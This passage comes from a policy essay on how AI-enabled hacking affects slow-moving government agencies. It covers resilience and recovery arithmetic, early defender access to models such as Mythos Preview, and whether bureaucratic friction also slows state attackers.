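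Part of the reason is that a breach often harms people outside the organization that failed to prevent it. This is also true of governments, since taxpayers suffer when someone steals their tax records. Agencies too have waited for a disaster, as when the US push for stronger logins in 2015 followed the theft from OPM. The NCSC's finding that attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses also supports Murphy and Stone's argument. In 2025 the NCSC had predicted a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that become more vulnerable.

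Their argument is weaker when someone else can make the investment. Britain's central scanning service gives a small council some protection without the expense of hiring its own experts, and cloud companies do the same for their customers. Neither can do much for an old payment program that runs on an agency's own mainframe.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI will keep improving quickly, but that the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with results that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. A break-in is often easy to check because it either works or it doesn't, while getting 40 offices to agree on a new login system is a slow, open-ended job. This pattern could therefore help attackers sooner than defenders.

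They treat slow institutions as a problem to work on, not a reason to give up. Their example is medicine, where clinical trials are a real bottleneck for AI-designed drugs and the next question is whether testing can be made faster. Similarly, an agency can ask which of its approvals protect the public and which only add delay.

They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to put more effort into resilience, which they call the most neglected defense. Resilience makes each attack less harmful without shortening the exposure window. If the pension office is exposed for 18 months and averages one successful attack a year, with each attack stopping payments for 30 days, it should expect to lose 45 days of payments. If it learns to restore payments in two days, the expected loss falls to three days. To get the same result by working faster, it would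 have to cut the window from 18 months to about five weeks. For payments, at least, practicing recovery may be the quickest improvement.

### Giving defenders AI first

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a policy report, proposes giving defenders AI tools before attackers get them. This would add to *L* in the formula, where a month of extra warning shortens a window by exactly as much as a month of faster work. A six-month head start is very valuable for a patch or a new login system, but it would cover less than 5% of an 11-year replacement.

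Anthropic tried this approach with Project Glasswing in April 2026. The company said its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws, some decades old, and it let selected technology suppliers use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers could, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Software makers have been repairing more flaws since then. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month.

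When suppliers find flaws before attackers do, agencies don't automatically get the same head start. Once a supplier publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find out what it fixed, and agencies have to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. If suppliers find a thousand more flaws early, an agency may have a thousand more patches to test. Finding flaws early still makes new and fully updated systems safer, but it helps much less when an agency is slow to install patches.

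Agencies get more from early access if they search their own systems for flaws. AISI used AI models to look for mistakes in the setup of its cloud systems. This made its research systems more secure, but AISI found that the methods in which people did more of the work gave clearer and more useful results. A team in the British government has also been testing frontier models in its own cyber defense, according to the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Public bodies can evidently use these tools, but they need skilled staff to use them well, and the British government is short of such staff.

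### Do slow institutions slow attackers too?

Many of the most capable hackers work for governments, so attackers also have to deal with budgets, lawyers and approvals. Lohn discusses other scholars' claims that cyber operations are fast once under way but slower at the level of strategy, and that competing authorities and difficult command hamper them. A government may also hold back because an attack could start a wider conflict. Some of the workforce at the NSA, which spies on foreign networks, lost access to Mythos 5 because of a White House decision. Defenders may therefore have somewhat more time to prepare for attacks by a foreign state than the latest model's release date suggests.

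However, attackers can skip much of what slows defenders. A hacking unit doesn't have to keep paying pensions while it tests a new tool. If its AI makes a mistake, the attack usually just fails, whereas a defensive AI that wrongly disconnects a payment server can leave thousands of people without money. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued similarly in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He cited security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that begins, "All offensive problems are technical problems."

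The warning time also depends on the fastest attacker. Suppose five groups that want an agency's records would need one, six, nine, 12 and 24 months to adopt a new AI tool. They average more than 10 months, but the agency has only one month before someone can use the tool against it. Criminal gangs are likely to be among the fastest, and Lohn notes that some include government hackers working on the side. Slow approvals in a foreign ministry therefore give little protection against ordinary theft and extortion, but they help more against attacks that only a state has the skill or motive to attempt, such as disabling a power grid at the start of a war.

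A long exposure window could enrich criminals and also shift power between countries. Lohn suggests that because hacking is cheap, a smaller and less advanced country may be able to threaten the many digital targets of a more advanced one. It could gain influence even if it seldom attacked. Offense-defense theory also predicts that rivals have more reason to strike when new technology helps attackers more than defenders.

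The war in Ukraine is some evidence against expecting too much from such threats. Russia has a large hacking force, but hacking played a fairly limited part in its invasion, which relied mainly on conventional weapons. Lohn thinks this somewhat supports the view that hacking is less useful to aggressors than people once believed. But Lohn wrote in 2025, before any model had completed The Last Ones, and cheaper and more capable attacks could make hacking more useful to them.
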